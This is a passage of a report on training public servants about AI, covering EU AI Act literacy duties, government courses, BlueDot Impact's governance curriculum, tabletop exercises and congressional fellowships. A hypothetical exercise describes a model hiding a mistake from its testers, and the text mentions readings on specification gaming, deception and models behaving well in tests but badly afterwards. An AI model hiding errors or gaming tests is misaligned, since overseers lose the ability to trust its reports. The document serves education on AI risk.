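The European Union placed a duty on organisations instead of setting up a course. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, its main law on the technology, originally required those who supply AI systems or use them professionally to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The duty has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It extends to governments because a public authority that uses an AI system counts as a "deployer", the Act's term for a professional user. A ministry that answers letters with a chatbot must therefore take steps on its staff's AI literacy, but the duty does not cover a ministry that only drafts rules about chatbots.

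In July 2026 the EU softened Article 4 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Organisations must still take measures to support literacy, but they do not have to guarantee a sufficient level for each individual, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). To help them, the European Commission must publish practical examples, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and an AI Board will draw up recommendations and common objectives, according to KI-Campus's *EU AI Act* (2026). KI-Campus, a German learning platform, welcomed the survival of the duty, but it has an interest in the duty because it provides AI courses.

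The Commission had proposed replacing the duty with an instruction to itself and the member states to encourage literacy, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament objected and adopted its own version of the package by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Law firms disagree about how much of Parliament's version survived. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the final Article 4 as less prescriptive than Parliament wanted, whereas Cuatrecasas describes it as almost word for word the same. Cuatrecasas is probably right, because the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* summarises Parliament's position as a duty to take steps to help improve literacy, which is very close to Lewis Silkin's description of the law.

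The softer wording is defensible, since no employer can guarantee what an employee understands. But it probably lets a public authority comply by offering a short online course, whether or not its staff learn much from it.

### National programmes elsewhere

Other states have set targets for their whole workforce. Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) says that Singapore has enrolled more than 60 percent of its officers in a core programme on data and AI since 2019, and that the UK planned to train 400,000 civil servants across England and Wales in 2025. Neither figure shows how many people completed the training. The report also cites trials of AI assistants with more than 25,000 British and Australian public servants, in which training was associated with confidence in using AI, though confident people may be more likely to sign up for training.

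The OECD's *General Short-Term Professional Development Program "Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence for Public Servants"* (2025) describes a smaller, more distinctive course in Ukraine, which a state school of public governance has offered since 2024. The course is voluntary and open to civil servants and local officials, who learn practical skills, study how officials in the EU and the United States use AI, and prepare their own projects. It also covers AI threats in the "information space" and aims to counter the spread of harmful AI-generated content. Ukraine is at war, and the designers evidently focused on propaganda because it was the AI risk that officials were most likely to meet.

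### The Government AI Campus

Apolitical, the learning platform that hosts Stanford's course for public servants, runs the largest online programme, the Government AI Campus. It opened in July 2023 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Apolitical aims to prepare one million public servants for "the age of AI". The Campus is free to them and offers courses in 11 languages, online events, a discussion forum and a six-minute self-assessment. Governments use it to supply their own training, though it isn't a government body.

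In July 2025 Apolitical published an account of the first two years. The claims in it have very different foundations.

| Claim | Figure | What Apolitical counted |
|---|---|---|
| Public servants reached | 100,000 | Everyone who visited the site and opened Campus material |
| Course learners | More than 62,000 | Enrolments |
| People at events | More than 9,000 | Attendees at over 30 events |
| Readiness checks | 4,000 | Completed self-assessments |
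| Likelihood of recommending a course | 8.6 out of 10 | Average score for the courses |
| Completion in the United Arab Emirates | 50.5% | Share of enrolled federal employees, after two months |
| Changed view of AI in Kenya | 40%, or "at least half" | One course-taker's account of sessions he ran himself |

After two years, the Campus had enrolled about 6 percent of the million people it hoped to prepare. The only completion rate is for the United Arab Emirates, which made the introductory course compulsory for more than 54,000 federal employees. If all of them enrolled, about 27,000 had finished by June 2025. They took the course on the government's own platform, and Apolitical doesn't explain whether its total of 62,000 includes them. If it does, most of the people on these courses may have been required to take them.

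The evidence of what the courses achieve is thinner, and consists mostly of interviews with people who liked them. In the Kenyan example, Edward Kipkalya, who works for a foundation that trains young leaders, took a Campus course and then held his own sessions for young public servants. Many of them feared that AI would take their jobs. By the end, 40 percent had come to see AI as a source of jobs and better services. Even if the figure is right, it measures how many people became more favourable to AI, so someone who left with a well-founded new worry would not have counted as a success.

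Apolitical's polls are more useful, though they should be read with some caution. In June 2024, 59 percent of 592 respondents used generative AI at work and 15 percent had received training in AI. In July 2025, the figures were 82 and 25 percent of 304 respondents. People who answer online polls about AI surely use it more than their colleagues do, so the usage figures are likely to be too high for government as a whole. The gap between use and training is large enough that it would probably also appear in a better sample.

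Public servants registered for online events about using AI in greater numbers than for one about regulating it. An event on how to use AI tools in government work drew 2,757 registrations and one on writing prompts drew 2,011, while "Regulating AI: Lessons from around the world" drew 845. This is sensible because most public servants don't regulate anything, but a platform that follows demand will end up teaching people to use AI rather than to regulate it.

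### Severe risk in the syllabuses

None of the published outlines mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The table compares the aims of the training and the risks the outlines do mention. It leaves out OPM's modules, which have no published syllabus.

| Training | Main aim | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training Act | Buying | Discrimination; privacy |
| GSA, 2024 series | Using and buying | Bias; privacy; attacks on AI systems; decisions nobody can explain |
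| GSA, agents course | Building | Reliability and safety of agents |
| Apolitical, four courses | Using | General risks in the public sector; ethical problems in healthcare |
| Ukrainian course | Using | Threats in the information space |
| Washington, DC | Using | Unsafe use of generative AI |

GSA's 2024 series gave the most time to risk. Eight of its 21 sessions were mainly about risk, on a generous reading of their descriptions. One was called "AI Safety & Robustness", but it was about safety in the engineering sense, as was the similarly named session at Stanford's boot camp.

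A few sessions came closer to AI safety. One explained how Stanford benchmarks language models, and another how to audit an AI system. A government would need both skills to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but the session descriptions mention only aims such as transparency, performance and ethical standards. GSA's course on building agents also covers safety, probably including how to keep agents within their permissions.

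The organisers of these large public programmes evidently did not set out to teach about severe risk, though a lecturer on "Future Trends in AI" could still have discussed superintelligence. Governments may also train some of their staff, especially those who test advanced models, in courses that they don't publish.

### Whether to teach literacy first

Most public servants will use AI tools long before they have to judge whether AI could escape human control. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory published in April 2026, more than double the number a year earlier. In July a member of Congress complained that AI and automation tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs had given staff incorrect information and slowed their work. The tax agency had lost employees with the skills to support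 AI. For most public servants, an hour of training on how to spot a chatbot's errors will be more useful than one on superintelligence.

Literacy also makes it easier to understand the later lesson on why a model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. An official who doesn't know how developers train a model or what a benchmark measures will find that argument hard to follow, and can only decide whether to trust the speaker.

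The later lesson isn't on any timetable, though teaching literacy first would be reasonable if another lesson followed. In 2025 Apolitical planned courses on climate, core AI skills and procurement. The revised Article 4 covers only literacy, and American law requires nothing beyond its six topics.

Someone who has attended a session called "AI Safety & Robustness" could also reasonably believe that she has studied AI safety, even though the government course never mentioned loss of control. If she later helps write rules for advanced models, she may treat loss of control as a fringe concern for that reason.

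Starting with literacy seems right for people who use or buy AI. It is much harder to defend for the small number who regulate it, and they don't need to wait for everyone else to finish. GSA already sorts its audience into tracks, and Apolitical offers separate courses for beginners, practitioners and leaders, so either could add a track for officials who write rules about AI. The United States wouldn't need a new law to do this, because agency heads can already add those officials to the covered workforce and OMB can add severe risk to the syllabus.

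## Courses and simulations devoted to AI safety

Stanford's boot camp and the large government courses spend little or no time on loss of control or catastrophic misuse, but some nonprofits run courses devoted almost entirely to these risks. Most of these are cohort courses, in which a small group reads set texts, usually over several weeks, and discusses them with a facilitator. The largest provider is probably BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that began in Cambridge, England. Another method is the tabletop exercise, in which participants make decisions as governments, companies or agencies in an imagined future.

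### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

The first course began as a fix for a reading group on AI safety at the University of Cambridge, where newcomers couldn't follow the discussion of technical papers and didn't return. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student there, put together a curriculum that introduced the arguments in order. In 2021 the organisers opened it to applicants around the world as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

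A full governance course followed within months. *AI Governance Course*, its announcement from about November 2021, describes 11 weeks of readings, group discussions, talks and a final project, at two to four hours a week. The organisers also promised information about careers, so the course was not only for people who already worked in policy.

The organisers founded BlueDot in August 2022. BlueDot Impact's *About us* dates its expansion into AI governance to 2023, although the governance course is clearly older. The date probably refers to the new version of the course that BlueDot designed that year, which it describes in *Who we are*. BlueDot counts 400 participants in its first course in 2022, and says it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 the total had passed 10,000, including people who studied biosecurity or technical AI safety and may never have studied governance.

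### The current course, unit by unit

The governance course now concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, it takes about 40 hours, more than twice as long as the sessions at Stanford's boot camp. For each of its six units, participants spend four to five hours on readings and exercises, then meet online for two hours in a small group led by a teaching fellow who works in AI governance. They can take one unit a week or one a day. The weekly version is easier to combine with a job, though six or seven hours a week is a lot when the legislature is sitting.

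Unit 1 of BlueDot Impact's course is about how to judge claims about AI. It opens with an essay on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and an overview of theories of governance. Later lessons cover evaluations, which are tests that developers and outside groups run on models, and system cards, in which developers report the results. BlueDot Impact also assigns work by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The unit ends with an exercise on briefings. This unit is probably the most useful for a government office, because a staffer who can read a system card can ask company representatives about results they would rather not discuss.

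BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covers who has power over AI and when they can use it. Participants read the policymakers' summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a comparison of AI companies' safety policies, and papers on how China sees the risks and how the UK could keep its influence. An essay on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race is optional. It seems a mistake not to spend some of the compulsory hours on the evidence for the race, because an official who accepts that a race is under way may conclude that any restraint helps the other side.

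In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, participants compare complete strategies for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI, and one of the texts examines the assumptions behind such strategies. The exercises are titled "Face off" and "Argue it out (with yourself)". Having participants argue against their own position is good practice for policy work and gives them some protection against simply absorbing the views of whoever chose the readings.

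Unit 4 covers severe risk most directly. Its first part takes two hours and 20 minutes and is about an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that recursive self-improvement might cause. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* cover how to prepare for one, national strategy for superintelligence, and how a small group could use AI to seize power. Participants spend another 80 minutes on essays that reframe the debate, including one that reconsiders alignment as a goal, and then an hour on an exercise about governing while AI progress accelerates. The unit spends more than twice as long on severe risk as Stanford's whole boot camp did in 2026, even on the most generous count.

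BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* covers questions on which people who take the risks of AI seriously still disagree. One is what to do about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The unit includes readings on the risks and benefits of releasing such models, on China's open models, and on training across many computers in different places. Another question is whether anyone should slow frontier development, and if so, who.

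BlueDot Impact's outline from June 2026 marks the unit's remaining three topics as works in progress: how much control governments should have over AGI, the prospects for international governance, and the geopolitics of AI capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Diplomats and national security officials would most want to study these topics, so the course was less useful to them while the topics were unfinished. BlueDot may have completed them since.

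The last unit of BlueDot Impact's course, *Unit 6*, is about careers. It is titled "Finding Your Leverage Point" and points participants to fellowships and other programmes before they get a certificate. A civil servant could use it to consider what she can do in her present job, but the material is mainly for people looking for another job.

### What changed after 2023

The version from the third quarter of 2023 started with much more basic material. According to a copy of the reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, the first week consisted of 100 minutes on machine learning, including videos on neural networks and gradient descent. Weeks 2 and 3 included 160 minutes on why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and why preventing one is hard. One reading explained specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers did not want.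 Others covered deception and the difficulty of measuring whether a system is safe.

The next five hours covered rules. Week 4 was about standards and regulation. Week 5 was about non-proliferation, or stopping dangerous AI from spreading, and focused on the chips that developers need. Week 6 covered international agreements, including a proposal to monitor countries' computing power to check that they keep to limits on large training runs. Participants finished with an hour on further proposals and 75 minutes of career advice. The reading for all eight weeks came to about eleven and a half hours.

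The 2026 course has no separate unit on machine learning or on the basic case for worrying about AI. BlueDot requires no technical background but tells applicants that some familiarity with AI capabilities and risks will help. Stanford also dropped its introductory lessons. The omission probably matters less for BlueDot's applicants, who chose a 40-hour course on frontier AI, than for congressional staff with a wide range of duties.

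People who already know the basics would probably do better with the newer course. In 2023, much of the reading was about rules and tests that people hoped to create. Participants can now study companies' safety policies and the results of evaluations. They also spend more time on the risk that AI could give a few people too much power. Officials may find this easier to connect with existing law than the risk of a machine escaping control. For beginners, BlueDot Impact's 2025 plan for a new set of courses included a two-hour introduction. It would replace some of the material the governance course has lost, but not the full four hours and 20 minutes of the first three weeks.

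No title in the current outline is obviously an argument that the danger is exaggerated. Participants debate what to do about severe risk much more than whether it is real. The course would prepare officials better if it included the strongest case that the risk isn't real, because they will certainly meet people who hold that view, some of whom run AI companies or sit in legislatures.

The course's format and reading have both changed. The details for 2024 come from AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* (BlueDot then ran the course under the AI Safety Fundamentals name), and those for late 2025 come from BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance*.

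| | 2024 | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 5 hours a week for 12 weeks | Less than 30 hours | About 40 hours |
| Group | About 6 people | About 9 people | "Small cohort" |
| Price | Optional payment | Pay what you want | Free |
| First audience on the course page | Policymakers who work on AI or want to | Policy professionals moving into AI governance | Technical people exploring governance |

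The 2024 course included four weeks for a project on a subject the participant chose, with weekly feedback from others doing similar work. BlueDot claimed that top projects had put people in touch with policy teams in national governments or had directly influenced policy. The 2026 course page mentions no final project. The project may have been the best part for a serving official, since she could have used it to draft something her office needed.

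BlueDot has also condensed the material into a shorter course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, which took about 15 hours over five consecutive days. Each day, participants read for two hours and then spent an hour and a half in discussion. The format would have suited policymakers who could set aside a week but didn't have time for a twelve-week course.

A place on the 2024 course cost BlueDot Impact roughly £600. In a fundraising document that year, BlueDot expected its average cost per student to fall from £1,200 to £550. Both are well below what Stanford spent on travel alone for each congressional staffer in 2022. When participants pay nothing, donors cover the cost. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a two-year grant of $2,468,511 to BlueDot, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024).

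### Who takes the course

The number of participants who hold public office is much harder to establish, because BlueDot's totals combine serving officials with students, engineers and everyone else. BlueDot lists the European Commission, the United Nations, NATO and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places where former participants work, but some of those people got their jobs after the course.

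One was evidently Matthew Bradbury, a former economist who became a senior AI risk analyst in the British government. In an endorsement on the 2024 course page, he called the course the first step in his AI safety career. Alexandra Souly, who later joined the government's AI Safety Institute, wrote that the course had prompted her to change career. These outcomes are good for BlueDot and possibly for the government, but the course helped supply new staff rather than train existing staff.

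BlueDot's stated mission is to build "the workforce that protects humanity", and it offers grants to people who want to change careers. Good Ventures describes the courses as a way to help people increase the impact of their careers and does not mention policymakers. Only 5 percent of the students on BlueDot's January 2022 technical alignment course already worked on AI safety when they started. The governance course surely attracts more people from government than the technical course did, but most participants probably hope to enter AI policy, and serving officials are a minority of unknown size.

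The course's role in recruitment raises a particular problem for officials. In 2024 BlueDot shared data with partner organisations, including the AI company Anthropic, so that they could find promising job candidates. On its course page that year, BlueDot promised to introduce participants to recruiters only with their permission. Most students would welcome an introduction, but an official who may soon regulate Anthropic has good reason to refuse one, and her employer may want to know about the arrangement before she enrols.

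### Versions for other countries and institutions

By early 2024, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world had reused its public curriculum. Most of the groups it names are at universities. Michelle Nie added slides and classroom activities to BlueDot's 2023 readings for a 2024 course at Sciences Po in Paris. Her *AI Governance* materials carry a licence that lets other teachers adapt them. Her course shows that a university can turn the reading list into an ordinary class at little cost, though its participants were students.

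In early 2024, BlueDot Impact reported that it was providing AI safety materials for UK policymakers. In August 2025, the National Health Service's online library for staff added BlueDot's course *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025). The course description covers extreme risks, standards and regulation, and foreign policy. The listing had no ratings, and it doesn't show whether anyone took the course.

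In Canada, the volunteer group AIGS offers a self-paced course that teaches people who are early in a policy career or new to AI how to join the discussion among Canadian policymakers. AIGS last updated the course in October 2025 and has advertised for a volunteer to take it over, because the group lacks the capacity to keep the content current. A nonprofit can write a course for one country fairly cheaply, but somebody must revise it every few months, and a national audience may be too small to attract a donor for that work.

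AIGS also hopes participants will contribute to its own goal of making advanced AI safe and preventing catastrophic harm. Few people would object to the goal, but hoping that participants will work toward it brings the course a little closer to advocacy.

GovAI, a nonprofit research centre that began at Yale University, has run a free course on American AI policy. People who attended in person received dinner, presumably because the sessions took place in the evening, a sensible arrangement for people with jobs.

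### How a tabletop exercise works

Cohort courses already include some role-play. BlueDot's 2024 sessions used it alongside debates and case studies. In a tabletop exercise, role-play takes up the whole session, and later events depend on the players' earlier decisions. Stanford's boot camp used one in 2023. In *Intelligence Rising*, one of the better-known exercises about AI, players lead governments and AI companies as the technology advances. RAND, an American research institute, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, have also designed exercises.

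In a typical exercise, each team has a role, some resources and aims that conflict with those of other teams. Each turn represents a few months or years. Teams negotiate, announce some actions and keep others secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using judgement or rolling dice against odds the designer has set, and describes the new situation to the players.

In a hypothetical turn, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and one AI company from each country. The facilitator announces that AI can now do most of the work of an AI researcher. The American company also learns from a private card that its newest model hid a mistake from its testers. The company has ten units of computing power to divide between studying that behaviour and building the next model.

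The Chinese company announced a new model in the previous turn, so the American company puts eight units into building and only two into safety. The American government asks whether the model is safe, and the company truthfully replies that testing continues. The government can take one action this turn, either ordering an independent test or restricting chip exports. It restricts exports. The Chinese government, which had been about to propose mutual inspections, drops the idea.

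In the simulation, the facilitator rolls a ten-sided die to decide whether the American company has a serious accident. Because the company put so little of its computing power into safety, a one, two or three means an accident. If it had split its computing power equally, only a one would have. The die shows seven, so nothing goes wrong. The company's players reasonably feel that they made the right choice, and they will probably make it again.

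After the game, the facilitator reads out the private card. The government's players discover that the company could answer their question honestly without telling them anything, and that they used their only action on something else. Having made this mistake, they are more likely to remember that companies know more about their models than regulators do, and to ask next time what the tests found, than if they had heard and agreed with the same point in a lecture.

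### Whose assumptions decide the outcome

The case for such exercises is that some knowledge comes only with practice. A player has to act before she has all the facts, persuade colleagues who want something else and deal with the consequences. She may discover, before a real crisis, that she doesn't know which agency has the power to order a test. Role-plays are also harder to skip than worksheets. In the 2021 course on AI safety, many participants didn't do the written exercises because their facilitators never asked about them.

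But the designer chose the odds of the dice in the example. If a company that neglects safety has a 30 percent chance of an accident each turn, the chance of at least one accident in five turns is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If the designer had chosen 3 percent, the chance would be about 14 percent, even if the players made exactly the same decisions. Most groups would leave the first game frightened and the second fairly relaxed. Nobody knows the true figure, so neither group would have learned how dangerous a race to build AI would be.

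Rules that involve no numbers can have the same effect. A designer who believes that governments always react to the last generation of AI might give the government's team its information one turn late. The team would then fall behind, and the players might conclude that governments cannot keep up. Similarly, if only the two companies can afford to train models, players will find that power over AI is concentrated in a few hands. Both beliefs may well be true, but the game doesn't confirm them, because the designer built them into the rules.

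Lectures and reading lists also contain assumptions, but a reader can stop at a sentence and disagree with it, while a player trying to win has little time to question the rules and may not know all of them. An exercise that feels realistic makes this worse, because people tend to trust what they have experienced.

The objection is much stronger against using an exercise as a forecast than against using it as practice. Players can practice asking the company the right questions however likely or unlikely the accident is, and it matters little for that purpose whether the imagined model is plausible. The designer's assumptions do the most harm when players come away with beliefs about what AI or China will do, since the people who play China in an American exercise are usually Americans making guesses.

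Facilitators can reduce the damage by showing players the odds after the game and asking which ones they would change. They could also replay one turn under different rules. In the invented example, the group might repeat the turn with a 3 percent chance of an accident and see whether the government still regrets restricting the chips. This takes perhaps half an hour and lets the players debate the designer's assumptions.

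### Live demonstrations

Watching a demonstration takes less effort than taking part in an exercise. A presenter runs an AI model in front of legislators and has it do something they may not have thought possible, such as imitating a colleague's voice or finding a flaw in software. This can show in a few minutes whether a model can do the task at all, when legislators might otherwise have to rely on experts who disagree.

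A demonstration is poor evidence of how often a model succeeds. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A presenter who tried such a task live would fail half the time, but one who recorded four attempts beforehand would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success to show. Demonstrations can also understate risk, because a model that refuses a dangerous request on stage may comply when somebody words it differently.

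Legislators can deal with much of this by asking how many attempts the presenter made, whether the public can use the same model, whether its safeguards were on, and how much it added to what a person could already do with a search engine. Staff who have studied evaluations and system cards would know to ask these questions, so a demonstration would probably teach them more after a course than before one.

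## Fellowships that place specialists in government

Placement fellowships select outside specialists, train them, and pay or arrange for them to work in a policy office for a fixed term. They aim to give policymakers someone in the office who can still answer questions a month after a demonstration. The host office can be a legislator's personal staff, a committee, an agency or a think tank. Its managers decide what the fellow does each day, but someone else usually pays the salary.

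### From application to last day

Applicants for TechCongress' 2027 fellowship wrote a technology policy memo and two essays, one on their qualifications and one on their motives. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, the first reviewers don't see applicants' names. Candidates who pass that stage have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and staff check references before they make an offer. The process takes eight to ten weeks. Most of a fellow's job is explaining technology to people who don't know it, so that skill counts as well as technical ability.

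The training is mostly about government. In January 2026, TechCongress held a three-week orientation in Washington. In the first week, fellows mapped the groups that deal with legislators on technology and learned how committees divide their work. The second week covered memos, letters and hearings, and two former fellows discussed their work on bills about algorithms and data privacy. The last few days were about choosing an office. None of these sessions covered how AI works. The fellows know the technology and need to learn what a committee does, which is roughly the reverse of Stanford's boot camp.

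Fellows then look for a host. TechCongress invites interested offices to a reception on Capitol Hill and arranges meetings, but each fellow interviews with offices and chooses one. Offices seem keen to host fellows. Open Philanthropy noted in 2021 that TechCongress had received seven offers for each fellow the year before. In 2019, 100 offices wanted one of 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). But fellows cost offices nothing, so these figures don't show how much an office would give up to have one.

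Once in the office, a fellow reports to a senior staffer, such as the legislative director, and does much the same work as permanent staff, according to TechCongress (2026). Early-career fellows in the 2027 cohort serve from January to October, with an optional two extra weeks. Orientation takes three weeks and finding an office takes about three more, which leaves roughly eight and a half months of work in the office. Fellows with at least eight years of experience stay until December and can add another month.

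Few bills become law in that time, and TechCongress warns applicants that fellows rarely get one passed. It judges success more by what fellows learn about Congress and about where they want to work next. Halfway through the term, its staff bring the cohort together to discuss job applications, and near the end each fellow can see a career coach. TechCongress says it hopes some fellows will keep working in Congress.

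### How outsiders may lawfully pay congressional staff

A nonprofit that pays for a legislator's adviser is giving the legislator something valuable, and Congress generally forbids such gifts. House rules prohibit "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that tops up a member's official budget. In 1977 a House ethics committee decided that this ban also covers donated services. According to the *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition*, the House Ethics Committee later applied that decision to Newt Gingrich, finding that he had misused a volunteer's services while assembling his staff to become Speaker.

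The 1977 decision made an exception for internships, fellowships and similar programmes that mainly educate the participant and don't give special interests an undue advantage. Fellowships depend on this exception. In another case in the 1990s, the committee objected to a volunteer "informal advisor" because his services weren't part of a clearly defined educational programme. A fellow can give a member much the same advice, but must be there primarily to learn.

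The House attaches conditions. An organisation with no ties to a congressional office should run the programme and be willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members may choose their own fellows, but neither they nor their staff may raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own office. The fellow should not have duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond adding to the fellow's own knowledge.

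In one of the committee's examples of the last condition, a scientist at a pharmaceutical company offers to spend a year with the Science Committee while the company continues to pay her. The Science Committee may accept, provided that she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit her employer. If an AI company paid for an engineer on the same terms, she would be barred from much of the work an office would want her to do, because so many technology bills affect AI companies. A nonprofit with nothing to sell is a more useful sponsor because it avoids most of this problem.

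The House defines a fellow as someone on a mid-career education programme who still receives her usual pay from a sponsoring employer. That fits the pharmaceutical scientist better than an engineer who has left her job to join a fellowship. However, in one of the committee's examples, a member may accept a visiting fellow who receives a stipend and health insurance from an educational programme in Washington, so the sponsor evidently doesn't have to be a previous employer.

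Fellows whom the House doesn't pay are not House employees, and they can't carry business cards that suggest they are. The House Ethics Committee recommends that offices still make them follow House rules, partly because the House technically cannot enforce those rules against them. If a fellow behaves badly in a member's name, the member may be held responsible.

The Senate has a similar ban and exception. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator decides whether a programme is primarily educational. Fellows who work full-time for the Senate for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. The Senate also requires more disclosure about pay. If a fellow stays for more than four weeks on outside money, the supervisor must publicly report who is paying and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the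 end. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* exempts only people who normally work less than eight hours a week.

These reports list the immediate payer, which for a TechCongress fellow is presumably TechCongress. A reader would have to look elsewhere to learn which foundations fund TechCongress.

The Senate's limit on what fellows may work on is harder to interpret because the Senate Ethics Committee words it in two ways. One version bars fellows whose money comes mainly from a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. The other applies the limit to fellows with any outside funder. The first version would largely exempt a nonprofit with many donors, while the second would cover it. The difference matters most for a nonprofit that relies heavily on one donor.

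It is also unclear what counts as a nonprofit's interests. A drug company's interests are fairly easy to list, but a charity that wants the government to handle AI well has some interest in every AI bill. If the rule covered interests that broad, it would stop the charity's fellows from doing the work they came for. Senate offices openly assign AI policy work to fellows, so in practice they must read the rule more narrowly, probably as covering financial interests or specific campaigns.

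The requirement that fellowships be educational is also awkward, because offices want help. The Senate committee says a lawful fellowship is not a way of performing the core functions of Senate employees, yet TechCongress tells applicants that they will operate much like regular staff. Its staff also describe the programme as education, and Khan calls it "a master's in Congress" in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. That is a fair description for an engineer who has never seen a committee hearing, but it becomes less convincing the longer a fellow stays and the more the office relies on her.

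Arrangements for paying fellows in executive agencies vary. Open Philanthropy planned to pay some people in its own fellowship directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. These organisations may still formally pay some fellows with part of that money, but the grants may have had other purposes.

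### Older fellowships, and the growth of TechCongress

Outside funding for people who work in Congress is neither new nor unique to AI. The American Political Science Association (APSA) runs a congressional fellowship that has included federal employees, sponsored by their agencies, since the 1960s, according to APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources*. These employees return to their government work afterwards. The programme also recruits political scientists and journalists, and APSA's *Fellowship FAQs* mention health professionals in the 2025–26 class funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation.

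AAAS brought the model to scientists and engineers. It places them in Congress and the executive branch, according to Longterm Wiki. Partner scientific societies sponsor some positions, and fellows may be able to renew after the first year, according to a MyPodcastData outline of Horizon's guide to the programme. The programme accepts chemists and geologists as well as computer scientists, so only some fellows are likely to know much about AI.

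TechCongress narrowed the model to technologists and to Congress. It began with two fellows in 2016 and placed 15 in 2026, which Khan says brought the total to nearly 140. In 2025 it counted 123 fellows over ten years and was aiming for 20 more in 2026, but only 16 arrived for orientation. Its *Where They're Serving* lists offices for 15 of them. The other may have dropped out, since TechCongress also claims that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement.

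TechCongress created a Congressional Digital Service Fellowship during the pandemic and an AI Safety Fellowship after AI became prominent. Neither became permanent. Instead, TechCongress has widened its main programme. In the early years it looked for people with scientific or technical training, according to Khan, but it has since taken journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists. In 2026 it tried recruiting specialists in climate, digital services, space and criminal justice. Congress needs help with all of these, but filling places with other specialists leaves fewer for AI specialists.

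Of the 15 TechCongress fellows placed in 2026, ten work for individual members and five for committees. Eight are with Democrats, six are with Republicans, and one is with the House Appropriations Committee, whose entry gives no party. TechCongress promises an equal split between the parties, and this is about as close as a group of 15 could get.

AI appears in nine of the 15 job descriptions. Kent Keil advises Senator Mike Rounds on AI, quantum technology and the workforce, and Jeremy Yu works for Representative Julie Fedorchak on AI and energy, including data centres. Alexander Koch's job description doesn't include the term AI, but he works for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on semiconductors and export controls, which partly determine who can train the largest models.

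None of the descriptions mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Each is only one line and leaves out most of the job, so someone working on AI for national security could still spend months on either topic. But the host office sets the agenda, so a specialist in AI safety who joins an office focused on privacy will probably spend the year on privacy.

Some fellows also work on improving how their office uses technology, although TechCongress tells applicants that the job is to advise on technology policy instead. La Chiara Landrum is helping the Appropriations Committee keep better track of its proceedings, and part of Evan Straka's job with Senator Mark Warner is to develop AI tools that help staffers do research. This work may be valuable to the offices, but it won't do much to improve their understanding of AI risk.

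### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

The largest of the newer programmes grew out of a hiring problem at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Remco Zwetsloot, who was recruiting for the center in 2019, met applicants who knew a great deal about AI but had never worked in policy, and hiring them seemed risky. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought this wasted the technical applicants, and there were few programmes he could send them to.

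Open Philanthropy, which was also the think tank's main funder, agreed to support a fellowship on a trial basis. According to its 2021 call for applicants, the fellowship was meant to help people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology try policy work. Fellows would work in executive agencies, Congress or think tanks for six or twelve months from 2022, and could renew once if the host and Open Philanthropy agreed. Anyone who did not find a host within the matching period would have to leave the programme.

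After one cycle, Zwetsloot moved the fellowship to a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022. Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class and gave the new organisation grants to help it launch. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the beginning, but by then some AI experts were criticising Open Philanthropy's influence.

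Horizon placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and January 2026, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The 2026 cohort has another 35, more than twice as many as the first. Horizon says the main obstacle to further growth is a lack of its own staff, which suggests that it still has good applicants and offices that want them.

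### A year in the Horizon Fellowship

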